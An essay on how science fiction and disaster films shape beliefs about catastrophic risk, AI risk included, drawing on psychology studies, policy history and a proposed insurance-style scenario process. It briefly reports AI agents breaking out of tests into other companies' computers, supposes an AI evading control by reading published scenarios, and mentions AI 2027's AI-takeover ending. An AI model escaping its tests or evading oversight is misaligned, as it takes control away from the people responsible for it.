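In the 1980s, astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids called the usual response the "giggle factor". When some scientists linked mass extinctions to impacts, a New York Times editorial of April 1985 said astronomers should leave it to astrologers to seek the causes of earthly events in the stars. The subject's associations with fiction also made it harder to take seriously. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) opens with an asteroid destroying part of Italy, after which humanity sets up a warning system called Spaceguard.

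Participants at the 1981 NASA workshop had already estimated the risk to civilization. After an asteroid passed fairly close to the Earth in 1989, Congress asked NASA for a study, and in 1992 NASA published a plan for a search named Spaceguard, after Clarke's. In July 1994 pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometer wide within a decade.

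The comet added little to what crater counts had already shown about how often the Earth gets hit, but it let people watch a large impact happen. Some of the mockery had a better basis. In the early 1990s, scientists at American weapons laboratories proposed deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives, and critics suspected them of looking for work after the Cold War.

### When dismissal was right

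In early 1910 astronomers detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the tail of Halley's comet, which the Earth was expected to pass through in May. The New York Times reported that the French astronomer Camille Flammarion thought the gas might end all life. Some people sealed their windows, and others bought "comet pills". Most astronomers found the idea ridiculous because the gas in a comet's tail is extremely thin. The encounter did no harm.

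Plenty of hopeful predictions also deserved to be dismissed. Luu quotes the inventor Buckminster Fuller's forecast that we would send people by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year each year.

Fuller's claim rested on a play on words, whereas in the three earlier histories Chladni had matching witness reports, Szilard had a mechanism, and the asteroid researchers had craters. It is reasonable not to investigate an unsupported claim because it sounds absurd, but absurdity is a poor reason to dismiss evidence that someone has already presented.

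Scott Alexander defends a broader use of the heuristic in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether that was fair. Alexander replied that every argument relies on absurdity at some point. A careful estimate that the building would cost ten times its budget still assumes that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else, and that they haven't secretly invented a way to do so. (In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the builders expected to finish 2.4 of its 170 kilometers by 2030.)

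Everyone has to stop questioning somewhere, so Alexander advises checking whether you stop too early. You do if things you called 1% likely happen a third of the time. He also recommends asking why a claim came up at all. For example, anyone who called the tower absurd had to explain why a government was spending $500 billion on it. Alexander's explanation was that the king was a megalomaniac and his advisers were afraid to disagree. Alexander was uneasy about this explanation, because explaining where a belief came from is an easy way to avoid arguing about whether it is true.

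### "That's science fiction"

People often dismiss AI risk by tracing it to films. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Robopocalypse* says machines are no more likely to menace us than vampires are. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who described part of the AI safety community as people who "saw Terminator too many times".

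How much a danger's appearance in science fiction should lower our estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely fiction is to depict an unreal danger than a real one. Suppose, for illustration, that fiction has depicted 90% of the unreal technological dangers that people seriously discuss and 80% of the real ones. The ratio is 9/8, so by Bayes' rule someone who had put the risk at 10% should lower it to about 9%.

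Even if every unreal danger appeared in fiction, the ratio could be no higher than 1/0.8, or 1.25. Cutting the odds of a danger a hundredfold would be justified only if no more than 1% of real dangers had appeared in fiction, which is hard to believe. Besides his atomic bombs of 1914, Wells wrote a story in 1894 about an anarchist who steals what he thinks is a tube of cholera bacteria. Both nuclear and biological weapons turned out to be real.

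Stories about machines that turn on their makers are probably about as likely to be written whether or not the danger is real. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", has robots wipe out humanity. Čapek wrote it before electronic computers existed and couldn't have known whether people would be able to control real thinking machines, so he was about equally likely to write the play either way.

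Most dangers that anyone could invent are unreal, including most of those in films, and a sensible prior already reflects that. Lowering the prior again because a danger appears in a film would count the same fact twice.

### The case for discounting

A better version of the objection is about the people who believe in the danger. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argues that constant dystopian fiction shapes the policy debate and draws attention away from more immediate problems. It quotes the business professor John Jordan, who observes that robots had more written about them before they went on sale than any other technology. In a television interview about AI risk, reported in BBC's *AI threats*, the presenter admitted that, having no experience of the subject, he thought of Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films.

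If films frighten people whether or not a danger is real, the number of frightened people is weaker evidence of danger. Suppose that without films, 60% of people would worry if the danger were real and 20% would worry if it weren't. Learning that a randomly chosen person is worried would then have a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose films frighten half of everyone else. The shares rise to 80% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.3. This is a good reason to give little weight to public alarm about AI, and some reason to discount experts who grew up on the same films. Measuring how strongly films affect people's estimates would require experiments.

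Legal critics of AI regulation add that mistakes made under fiction's influence could be lasting. A moratorium on advanced AI might be hard to lift because people tend to favor existing rules, and a licensing system could protect large companies from competition. The critics want policymakers to account for fiction's influence before deciding anything. The drawbacks they describe are real, but they bear on what to do about a risk and not on how large it is.

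Anyone who corrects for stories that make AI seem dangerous should also correct for stories that make caution seem unwise. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine lists Frankenstein and the murderous computer HAL 9000 among the familiar stories that people fall back on when they don't understand AI, but she focuses most on the Cold War. After a Google program beat the world's best players of the board game Go, commentators called the event China's "Sputnik moment". Boine argues that this comparison made an AI race with China seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive.

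The link to fiction can also make people less worried. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, a director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, recalls that when the institute first began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. The institute regards the Terminator as an obstacle. A reader who finds killer robots silly may reject the whole subject of AI risk. In Caltech's *From Sci-Fi to Sci-Fact*, the computer scientist Yisong Yue calls many of the details in such films "completely ludicrous" and says that if AI did cause great harm, it would happen in a very different way. His objection to the plots doesn't settle how likely the harm is.

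The standard reply is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says an argument should be judged on its merits, not on the pedigree of whoever makes it. A novel partly inspired Szilard's secrecy, but he was still right about the bomb. This reply works when there is an argument to examine, but not when the only evidence is that someone is worried, because then the source of the worry matters a lot.

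Examining arguments also takes time, and nobody can do it for every alarming claim. The machine learning researcher David Krueger makes this point in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, which collects eight quick reasons a busy colleague might have for ignoring existential risk from AI. One is that the concern came from Hollywood rather than from AI researchers. Another is that only outsiders worry about it. That was false even then, and commenters named prominent researchers who were worried. A more senior researcher complained that Krueger had written some of the reasons as straw men.

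The editor of a newsletter on AI alignment, commenting on the original post, said that six of the eight objections still made him more skeptical after he had studied the arguments. They included the poor record of past doomsayers, the lack of a concrete account of how the disaster would happen, and the difficulty of testing the claim, but not the resemblance to science fiction. Most of the six, unlike that resemblance, can get weaker or stronger as evidence comes in. For example, one was that nothing in researchers' experience with their own systems suggested a danger, which became harder to defend after AI agents broke out of their tests and into other companies' computers.

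## How stories change what people think likely

Films can change how likely people think a danger is, even though its appearance in a film is hardly any evidence of whether it is real. Eliezer Yudkowsky found that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half of his listeners began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that people who do this treat a film as a historical case, though not as a prophecy. They ask "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" in the tone they might use about a war in fourteenth-century Italy.

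Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that brain implants wouldn't make people much smarter, because a character with very advanced implants in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending a fictional character's abilities. Vinge's portrayal is weak evidence of what he expected from implants, but it doesn't show what implants would actually do.

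### Why films leave out the dull disasters

Writers choose plots that will hold an audience. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilization to take its place. He thought this might be much more probable than a robot invasion that human heroes fight off, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He called the tendency to overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories "good-story bias".

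This bias could be strong. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible disasters would make a good film, and that studios have filmed half of those but only 1% of the other 900, which are dull. Audiences will have seen 50 dramatic disasters and 9 dull ones. Anyone who judges by these films will think that about 85% of possible disasters are dramatic, when the true share is 10%.

Bostrom proposes correcting for good-story bias by giving more probability to boring hypotheses and less to exciting ones. He expected this to shift probability toward existential risks that are hard to turn into a plot, and possibly to raise the estimate of total existential risk. The correction only makes sense for intuitions that came from stories. Asteroid impacts are dramatic, but estimates of how often they happen come from craters and telescopes, so those estimates don't need this correction.

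### One path out of many

Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for drama isn't enough, because a story has no room for uncertainty. A novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, down to the color of a character's earrings, while a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes or say "I don't know". He wrote a parody of a story that keeps the uncertainty, in which the hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being a crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black discus.

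Yudkowsky uses bits to measure how much all that detail lowers a story's odds of coming true. One bit of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds of a claim. He treats the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, which means its odds before any evidence are 1 to $2^{100}$.

| Bits of evidence in favor | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in $10^{30}$ |
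| 50 | about 1 in $10^{15}$ |
| 90 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 107 | 99% |

It takes 98 bits of evidence to make the capsules in *The Matrix* worth serious thought, and only a few more to make them nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is needed to single out this possibility from the others. A person who opens a discussion by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has singled it out without that evidence.

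The 100-bit figure is illustrative, and it depends on how much of the plot one includes. Someone who says "like *The Terminator*" may only mean "AI that turns against people". That claim has far fewer details and may need only a few bits of evidence to deserve attention. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when mentioning the film also brings in the rest of its plot.

Stories can limit the questions people ask about the future. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humanity after a long war, so people ask who would win rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much the result depends on how people build the first ones. Journalists have asked whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which leaves out every future that isn't in either film. A novel can still make someone consider a real possibility, as one by H. G. Wells did for Leo Szilard,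 but it isn't evidence of how likely that possibility is.

### How easily examples come to mind

Psychologists have tested several ways in which stories could change how likely people think an event is. One is availability, a shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can make accidents seem as deadly as diseases. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reported experiments on this shortcut with 877 people. In one, people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or the reverse, and then said whether it had more men or more women. Of the 99 people, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

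Ease of recall seems to matter more than the number of examples. In a later experiment, people recalled twelve occasions when they had been either assertive or unassertive. Those who recalled assertive behavior then rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled unassertive behavior. Finding twelve examples is hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't assertive. The effect disappeared when the experimenters gave them another reason for the difficulty. If films work in the same way, one that everybody remembers at once could affect people's estimates of a risk more than many that they struggle to recall.

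Picturing a rare event for themselves can also change how likely people think it is. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence. The suspect said the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people who would also match.

### Details that make a story more convincing

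A detailed claim can never be more probable than the same claim without the details, but people often think it is, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known experiment, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. Yudkowsky recounts in his paper on cognitive biases that 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

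An experiment with a die rules out the explanation that the students took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and 125 students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% bet on it, apparently because they expected a mostly green die to produce more greens.

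Professionals make the same mistake about world events. At a forecasting congress, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave significantly higher estimates of the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. In another study, business students about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights and $7.44 for cover on the whole trip.

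A film plot is a conjunction of many events. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI starts a nuclear war in a tenth of all possible AI catastrophes, and that an organized human resistance survives in a tenth of those. The outline of *The Terminator* then covers 1% of AI catastrophes, and adding time travel lowers that share. A viewer who finds the film more believable than the bare statement "AI causes a catastrophe" mistakes the less likely claim for the more likely one.

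Multiplying many cautious guesses in a step-by-step model of nuclear war produces the opposite error, an answer that is too low. People who hear a story usually don't multiply at all. They overestimate the chance that seven events with a 90% probability will all happen, which is only 48% if the events are independent. They also underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events with a 10% probability will happen, which is 52%. Yudkowsky points out that extinction is a risk of the second type, since any one of several causes would be enough. He adds that detailed stories can also be too reassuring, such as a plan in which a UN commission develops a dangerous technology first and keeps it from spreading until defenses are ready. Each detail makes the plan sound more solid but is one more thing that has to go right.

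### Imagining an outcome

Thinking through an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without evidence for it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining alone was enough. Earlier studies had asked people to explain how a hypothetical event might come about, so their own explanations could have persuaded them. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In other experiments, people who imagined winning a contest or getting arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

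Trying to imagine an outcome can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In 1985, psychologists at Arizona State University told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also tried to imagine having it thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when they were hard to picture.

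If a forecaster asks people to picture one of Bostrom's boring scenarios, an extinction with no villain, battle or warning, they may end up less worried than before, because they struggle to picture it and take that as a sign that it won't happen. Films make the disasters they show easier to picture, which could widen the gap between how likely those disasters seem and how likely the rest do.

### Absorption and false facts

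People who get lost in a story, a state psychologists call transportation, may also stop arguing with it. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had students read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed the readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that fit the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. It made little difference whether the experimenters had called the story fact or fiction. But they mostly measured absorption and didn't control it, so the link may partly exist because readers who already feared psychiatric patients found the story more gripping.

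There is better evidence that people pick up false facts from fiction, because experimenters can choose which facts to put in. In 2003, Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues gave people short stories containing both correct and incorrect information about the world, then a general knowledge quiz. Readers used both kinds in their answers. A 2014 study by David Rapp and colleagues found that people used false information less when it came from a story with a fantastic setting than from one with an ordinary setting, though they still used some. Science fiction may therefore mislead readers less than a realistic thriller does.

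Only a few experiments have used a full-length film about a future technology. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, about an aging jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a comparison film without robots. Those who saw the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of what such robots could do. The difference was about one point on a five-point scale, and it lasted at least two weeks. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use a robot, and with so few students the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate effect.

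The students didn't choose their film, so this is good evidence that the film caused the clearer picture. It also suggests that forming a clearer picture is separate from changing one's judgment. Appel and colleagues suspect that understanding the robots better made some viewers like them more and others like them less.

### Two disaster films

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. It is hard to say how likely Americans already thought nuclear war was. *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a 1981 poll in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) describes a Pittsburgh survey in which people put the chance of one within their lifetimes at one in three on average; a Chicago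 survey found one in two. Because the answers vary so much with the question and the place, they are a poor baseline for detecting a small change after the film.

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and again afterwards. People's estimates of the probability of nuclear war had changed. They also thought they were less likely to survive one, were less keen to survive it, and were less confident that they could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

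Many of the changes also showed up in people who hadn't watched the film. Suppose viewers' average estimate rose from 30% to 40% and non-viewers' rose from 30% to 37% (invented numbers). Viewers' answers would have risen by 10 points, but only 3 of those would be specific to watching the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute the shared part to the enormous public argument about the film, which is plausible, but the news was also alarming. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms control talks because new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. A before-and-after survey can't separate the effects of the public argument and the missile news.

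The film changed opinions about policy much less. Overpeck concludes that it had little effect on support for a nuclear weapons freeze, although supporters had hoped, and opponents had feared, that it would increase that support. There wasn't much room for an increase, since 77% of Americans already favored a freeze if both sides joined it, according to Fiske.

*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, shows global warming shutting down an ocean current and setting off a new ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, expected the film to make people picture climate change as sudden instead of gradual, according to his grant summary on Grantome. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), he reported that 83% of Americans who had seen the film were somewhat or very worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers also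 thought effects such as the flooding of major cities were more likely than non-viewers did. But national opinion barely moved, because only about a tenth of American adults saw the film in theaters.

People who already worry about the climate may be more likely to see a film about it. The 11-point gap is therefore probably an upper estimate of the film's effect on its audience.

### What people take from films about AI

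Fewer people than one might expect think first of science fiction when asked about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* series. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Only 56 people, or 3%, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

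The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. The amount of science fiction people watched didn't predict their initial support for AI or how that support changed over the six months. The survey was large enough to rule out a big average effect. Viewing mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended up about 0.6 points more supportive than people who didn't watch it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Among fans, those who often talked about technology ended up 0.9 points less supportive than those who never did.

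Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive, made fiction's friendly machines seem more realistic, while conversations focused on the frightening ones. But these combined effects explained less than 1% of the variation in people's attitudes, and the survey didn't record what anyone talked about. The survey questioned the same people twice, so it can show which came first, but it can't rule out that something else about frequent talkers turned them against AI. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, support for AI was lowest when people saw a menacing image, such as the *Terminator* computer Skynet, with a text about AI's dangers. The experiment is stronger evidence of cause, but only for what people say shortly after seeing a picture.

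Supporting a technology is also different from believing it will happen. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults how likely people were to develop two speculative technologies, one for uploading minds to computers and one for making other planets habitable. People who felt more immersed in the science fiction they watched rated both as more likely. The amount they watched was linked to their rating for planets but had no clear overall link to their rating for uploading. The links were weak and came from a single survey, so it may simply be that people who expect amazing technologies enjoy science fiction more.

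Interviews show more clearly how people use films when they think about the future. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–2022 and half in 2024–2025. None studied a technical subject. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

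Students easily described bad futures, such as machine uprisings and dictatorships, and about a third just named a film and assumed the interviewer knew the rest. Their good futures were short and vague, or resembled the present with more conveniences, such as robots that do the dishes and houses that obey spoken commands. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it themselves.

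Only two of the students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it greatly exaggerated some truth, and expected a milder version of the same problems. They tended to place the really bad outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Students in the later group, many of whom had used ChatGPT, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

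Sixty students from one city can't show how common this is, and a student who has just had to imagine a terrible future will naturally think of a film. But they gave a clear example of a fictional prior by starting from the plot and toning it down. This can produce a sensible answer if the plot involves roughly the right kind of danger. It fails for dangers that aren't a milder version of any film plot, and nothing in the films supports a delay of 100 years. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were already a small example of machines acting outside human control.

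### How one film can produce both belief and dismissal

*The Day After Tomorrow* had a different effect in Britain. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed 300 people at a cinema in Norwich just before and just after they saw the film. Afterwards, they were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they wanted to do something about it. But they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had before the film.

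Everyone surveyed had bought a ticket, so differences between viewers and non-viewers can't explain the change. But no comparison group watched another film, and people who answer the same questions twice in an evening may try to give answers that look thoughtful. The result is good evidence of a short-term effect but weak evidence that it lasts.

How much people worry about an event and how likely they think it is can change separately. Fiske found that Americans in the early 1980s gave nuclear war a substantial probability but seldom worried about it, and described it mostly in abstract terms such as "utter destruction". A film shows concrete images instead, such as frozen bodies and flooded streets, which can make people more worried even if they don't think the event has become more likely.

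The Day After Tomorrow can also make viewers think abrupt climate change is less likely, because it ties a real possibility to an unbelievable plot. Scientists disagreed about how likely the ocean current was to shut down, but none thought a shutdown would bury New York in ice within days. A viewer who rejects the ice may reject the shutdown along with it. Suppose someone gave a 50% chance to serious harm from gradual warming and a 10% chance to an abrupt change. After the film, they might say 60% and 5%. Lowe and colleagues found this pattern, with viewers more worried than before but also more dismissive of the extreme case.

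People also react to the same film in opposite ways. A few of the students in Budapest became more positive about AI because they thought films were so unfair to it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. If a film raises the estimates of a third of its audience by ten points and lowers those of another third by ten points, the average doesn't change, and a survey that compares averages will find no effect. The American survey found no overall link between science fiction and support for AI, which could be because opposite reactions cancelled out or because there was no effect.

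A better test would randomly assign people to watch either a film about an AI catastrophe or an unrelated film. Before the film and again some weeks later, everyone would estimate the probability of the catastrophe in the AI film, of a duller one that no film has shown, and of any AI catastrophe at all. If the first estimate rose and the second fell, the film would have changed which dangers people thought of, even if the third stayed the same.

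## Films, novels and written scenarios in official planning

The evidence that fiction has changed policy comes from diaries, interviews and the dates of decisions, because researchers cannot run randomized experiments on how films affect presidents. This evidence is strongest when an official saw or read a work of fiction, asked a specific question about it, and then acted on the answer.

### Stories that reached people in power

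The best example is the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. According to *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, Vessey told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

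The film almost certainly prompted Reagan's question, because he described its plot when he asked it. The film deserves less credit for the directive, because the people who answered him already knew about the weakness. The screenwriters had consulted one person who knew about it, Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had warned about it in 1967.

Reagan also saw *The Day After* in October 1983, about six weeks before the broadcast. The Open University's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023) quotes his diary, where he wrote that the film was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. That was already his policy, so the diary is weak evidence that the film changed what he did. He did become more conciliatory toward Moscow from that autumn, but the historian Luc-André Brunet, interviewed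 by The Open University, calls the film one factor among many and thinks that crediting it with redirecting the Cold War would go too far. There were other reasons for alarm: the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in early November, as Overpeck recounts, its military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a first strike.

The evidence is also mixed on whether Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, influenced policy. The New York Times reported in 1998 that the book had alarmed Bill Clinton so much that he asked intelligence experts whether the plot was credible. He signed new counterterrorism directives that May. The novel may have made the subject more urgent for him, but it was already on the agenda. A cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, Iraq had admitted to making biological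 weapons the same year, and Clinton had signed an earlier directive on terrorism.

Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, said in a radio interview in February 2021 that the film *Contagion* had influenced him. He said he had learned from it that the worst arguments over a vaccine come after its approval, when people fight about who gets it first, and that he had pressed for 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine. He added that the film wasn't his main source of advice. The only evidence for its influence is his own account, which he gave when the vaccination campaign was going well. The United States agreed to buy 300 million doses of the same vaccine in the month Britain made its deal, so governments had other reasons to order a lot.

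Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI in 2023, before he signed an executive order on AI that October. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. This is weak evidence that fiction shaped policy, because the White House had already negotiated safety commitments with AI companies, which it announced nine days after the film opened in July. Fiction contributed even less to planning for asteroids. Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* gave the Spaceguard search its name, but the risk estimates came from craters and telescope observations.

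Several of these stories contained correct information, usually because the writers had asked specialists. *WarGames* correctly showed that outsiders could get into sensitive computers, but wrongly showed a computer in charge of the missiles. *Contagion*, which an epidemiologist advised on, correctly showed that vaccines would be in short supply at first. The virus in *The Cobra Event* was invented, but the Soviet Union had tried to engineer more dangerous pathogens. *The Day After* gave a more realistic picture of nuclear war than some officials did. Overpeck quotes a deputy undersecretary of defense who thought people could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it".

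The accurate part of each story described how a disaster might unfold, but none of the stories gave any information about how likely it was. Reagan and Clinton therefore used fiction sensibly when they asked experts whether the plots could happen, and the experts' answers were the evidence.

### What planners get from writing stories

Some organizations write their own stories to help them plan. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped, as happened in 1973. Oil prices had been stable for decades, so extrapolating from the record would have missed this. A scenario like Shell's gives planners another possibility to consider and lets them work out what they would do about it.

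Carpenter and his colleagues think this is especially valuable for AI because of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. This is the belief, common on flood plains, that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. Cybersecurity specialists recommended the novel *Ghost Fleet* to them for a similar reason. Its plot includes cyberattacks on American infrastructure that have never happened, but its authors consulted widely on military technology.

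The drawback of a detailed scenario is that it makes one path feel likely. In experiments, people rated a specific story as more likely than the general event that included it. A planner who has read forty pages about an oil embargo may start to neglect every other reason the oil price could change.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues try to keep the benefit of scenarios and limit the drawbacks by having some people write the story and others estimate the numbers. This process, which they call dark speculation, starts from their division of catastrophes into unimagined, imagined and observed ones. In their model, an unimagined event becomes imagined if someone writes it down, or observed if it happens, and people never forget it. The purpose of writing scenarios is to imagine an event before it happens.

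The process is based on a terrorism-insurance exercise about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Congress set up the federal terrorism-insurance program after the attacks of September 2001, when many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and the government agreed to share the largest losses. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT and a plume that drifted about 10 kilometers to the northeast. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and medical costs for workers in the affected zone. Their task was mainly to estimate losses, not the probability of the attack.

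Carpenter and colleagues would add the probability and repeat the exercise many times:

1. A team of writers, who could be people or AI systems, produces a detailed catastrophe with actors, a sequence of events and a setting.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. An agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the story and the numbers, and asks for another story.

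In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves it in twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people. They also recommend stories with a turning point at which someone could have prevented the loss. In this example, the turning point is the terrorist's request to the AI system, and they imagine a monitoring rule that would alert security agencies. A story like this can suggest a useful precaution even if nobody trusts the estimate of its probability.

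The loss model is standard in insurance. In it, catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and each causes a loss that varies in size, with average $\xi$. The expected loss per year is $\lambda\xi$, and the agency sums this across scenarios. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
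| Attack on a city's transport | 1 in 200 | $4 billion | $20 million |
| Shutdown of a country's ports | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Long failure of the power grid | 1 in 10,000 | $2 trillion | $200 million |

The total is $270 million a year. An analyst who never writes scenarios might still think of some of this risk. If they count 30% of each row, they will include $81 million and miss $189 million. The average is a poor guide to any particular year, because in about 99.4% of years nothing on the list happens. The standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $20 billion, almost all of it from the grid failure.

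The underwriters need to be independent of the writers because someone who has spent weeks making a plot coherent is badly placed to judge whether it will happen. Carpenter and colleagues worry about "hyperanxiety", in which one inflated estimate pushes the total high enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. Independent underwriters can read a story about the end of the world and still estimate the risk as close to zero. Separating the two groups doesn't help, however, if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers.

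### What remains untested

Carpenter and colleagues present a mathematical model but no trial, and they say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it. They prove that speculating about imagined events works better than ignoring them, but the proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nearly guarantees the result.

That assumption is doubtful. Added detail misled even professional forecasters in the experiment about Poland, and it could also mislead underwriters who have never met a story's writers. An easy test would be to give half the underwriters the full story and the other half a one-sentence description of the general event. If the first group gave higher probabilities, the detail would be inflating their estimates.

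Underwriters also need to know which event they are pricing. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner of Atlanta at eleven on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so a useful figure has to cover a wider class, such as radioactive bombs in American cities. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details of a story matter when choosing the class, but they don't answer the question. The classes also can't overlap, or the agency will count the same losses twice.

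They acknowledge other limits. The model treats catastrophes as independent, although attacks may come in clusters and a power failure can bring down other systems. The scenario writers may prefer dramatic plots. An AI system that wanted to evade control could read the published scenarios and do something that isn't in them, which is a reason to keep some of them private. A long list might also make analysts complacent about what is still missing from it.

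### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote both the story and the forecasts in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding and then its research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. It has one ending in which the race with China continues and AI replaces humanity, and another in which people slow AI development and keep control.

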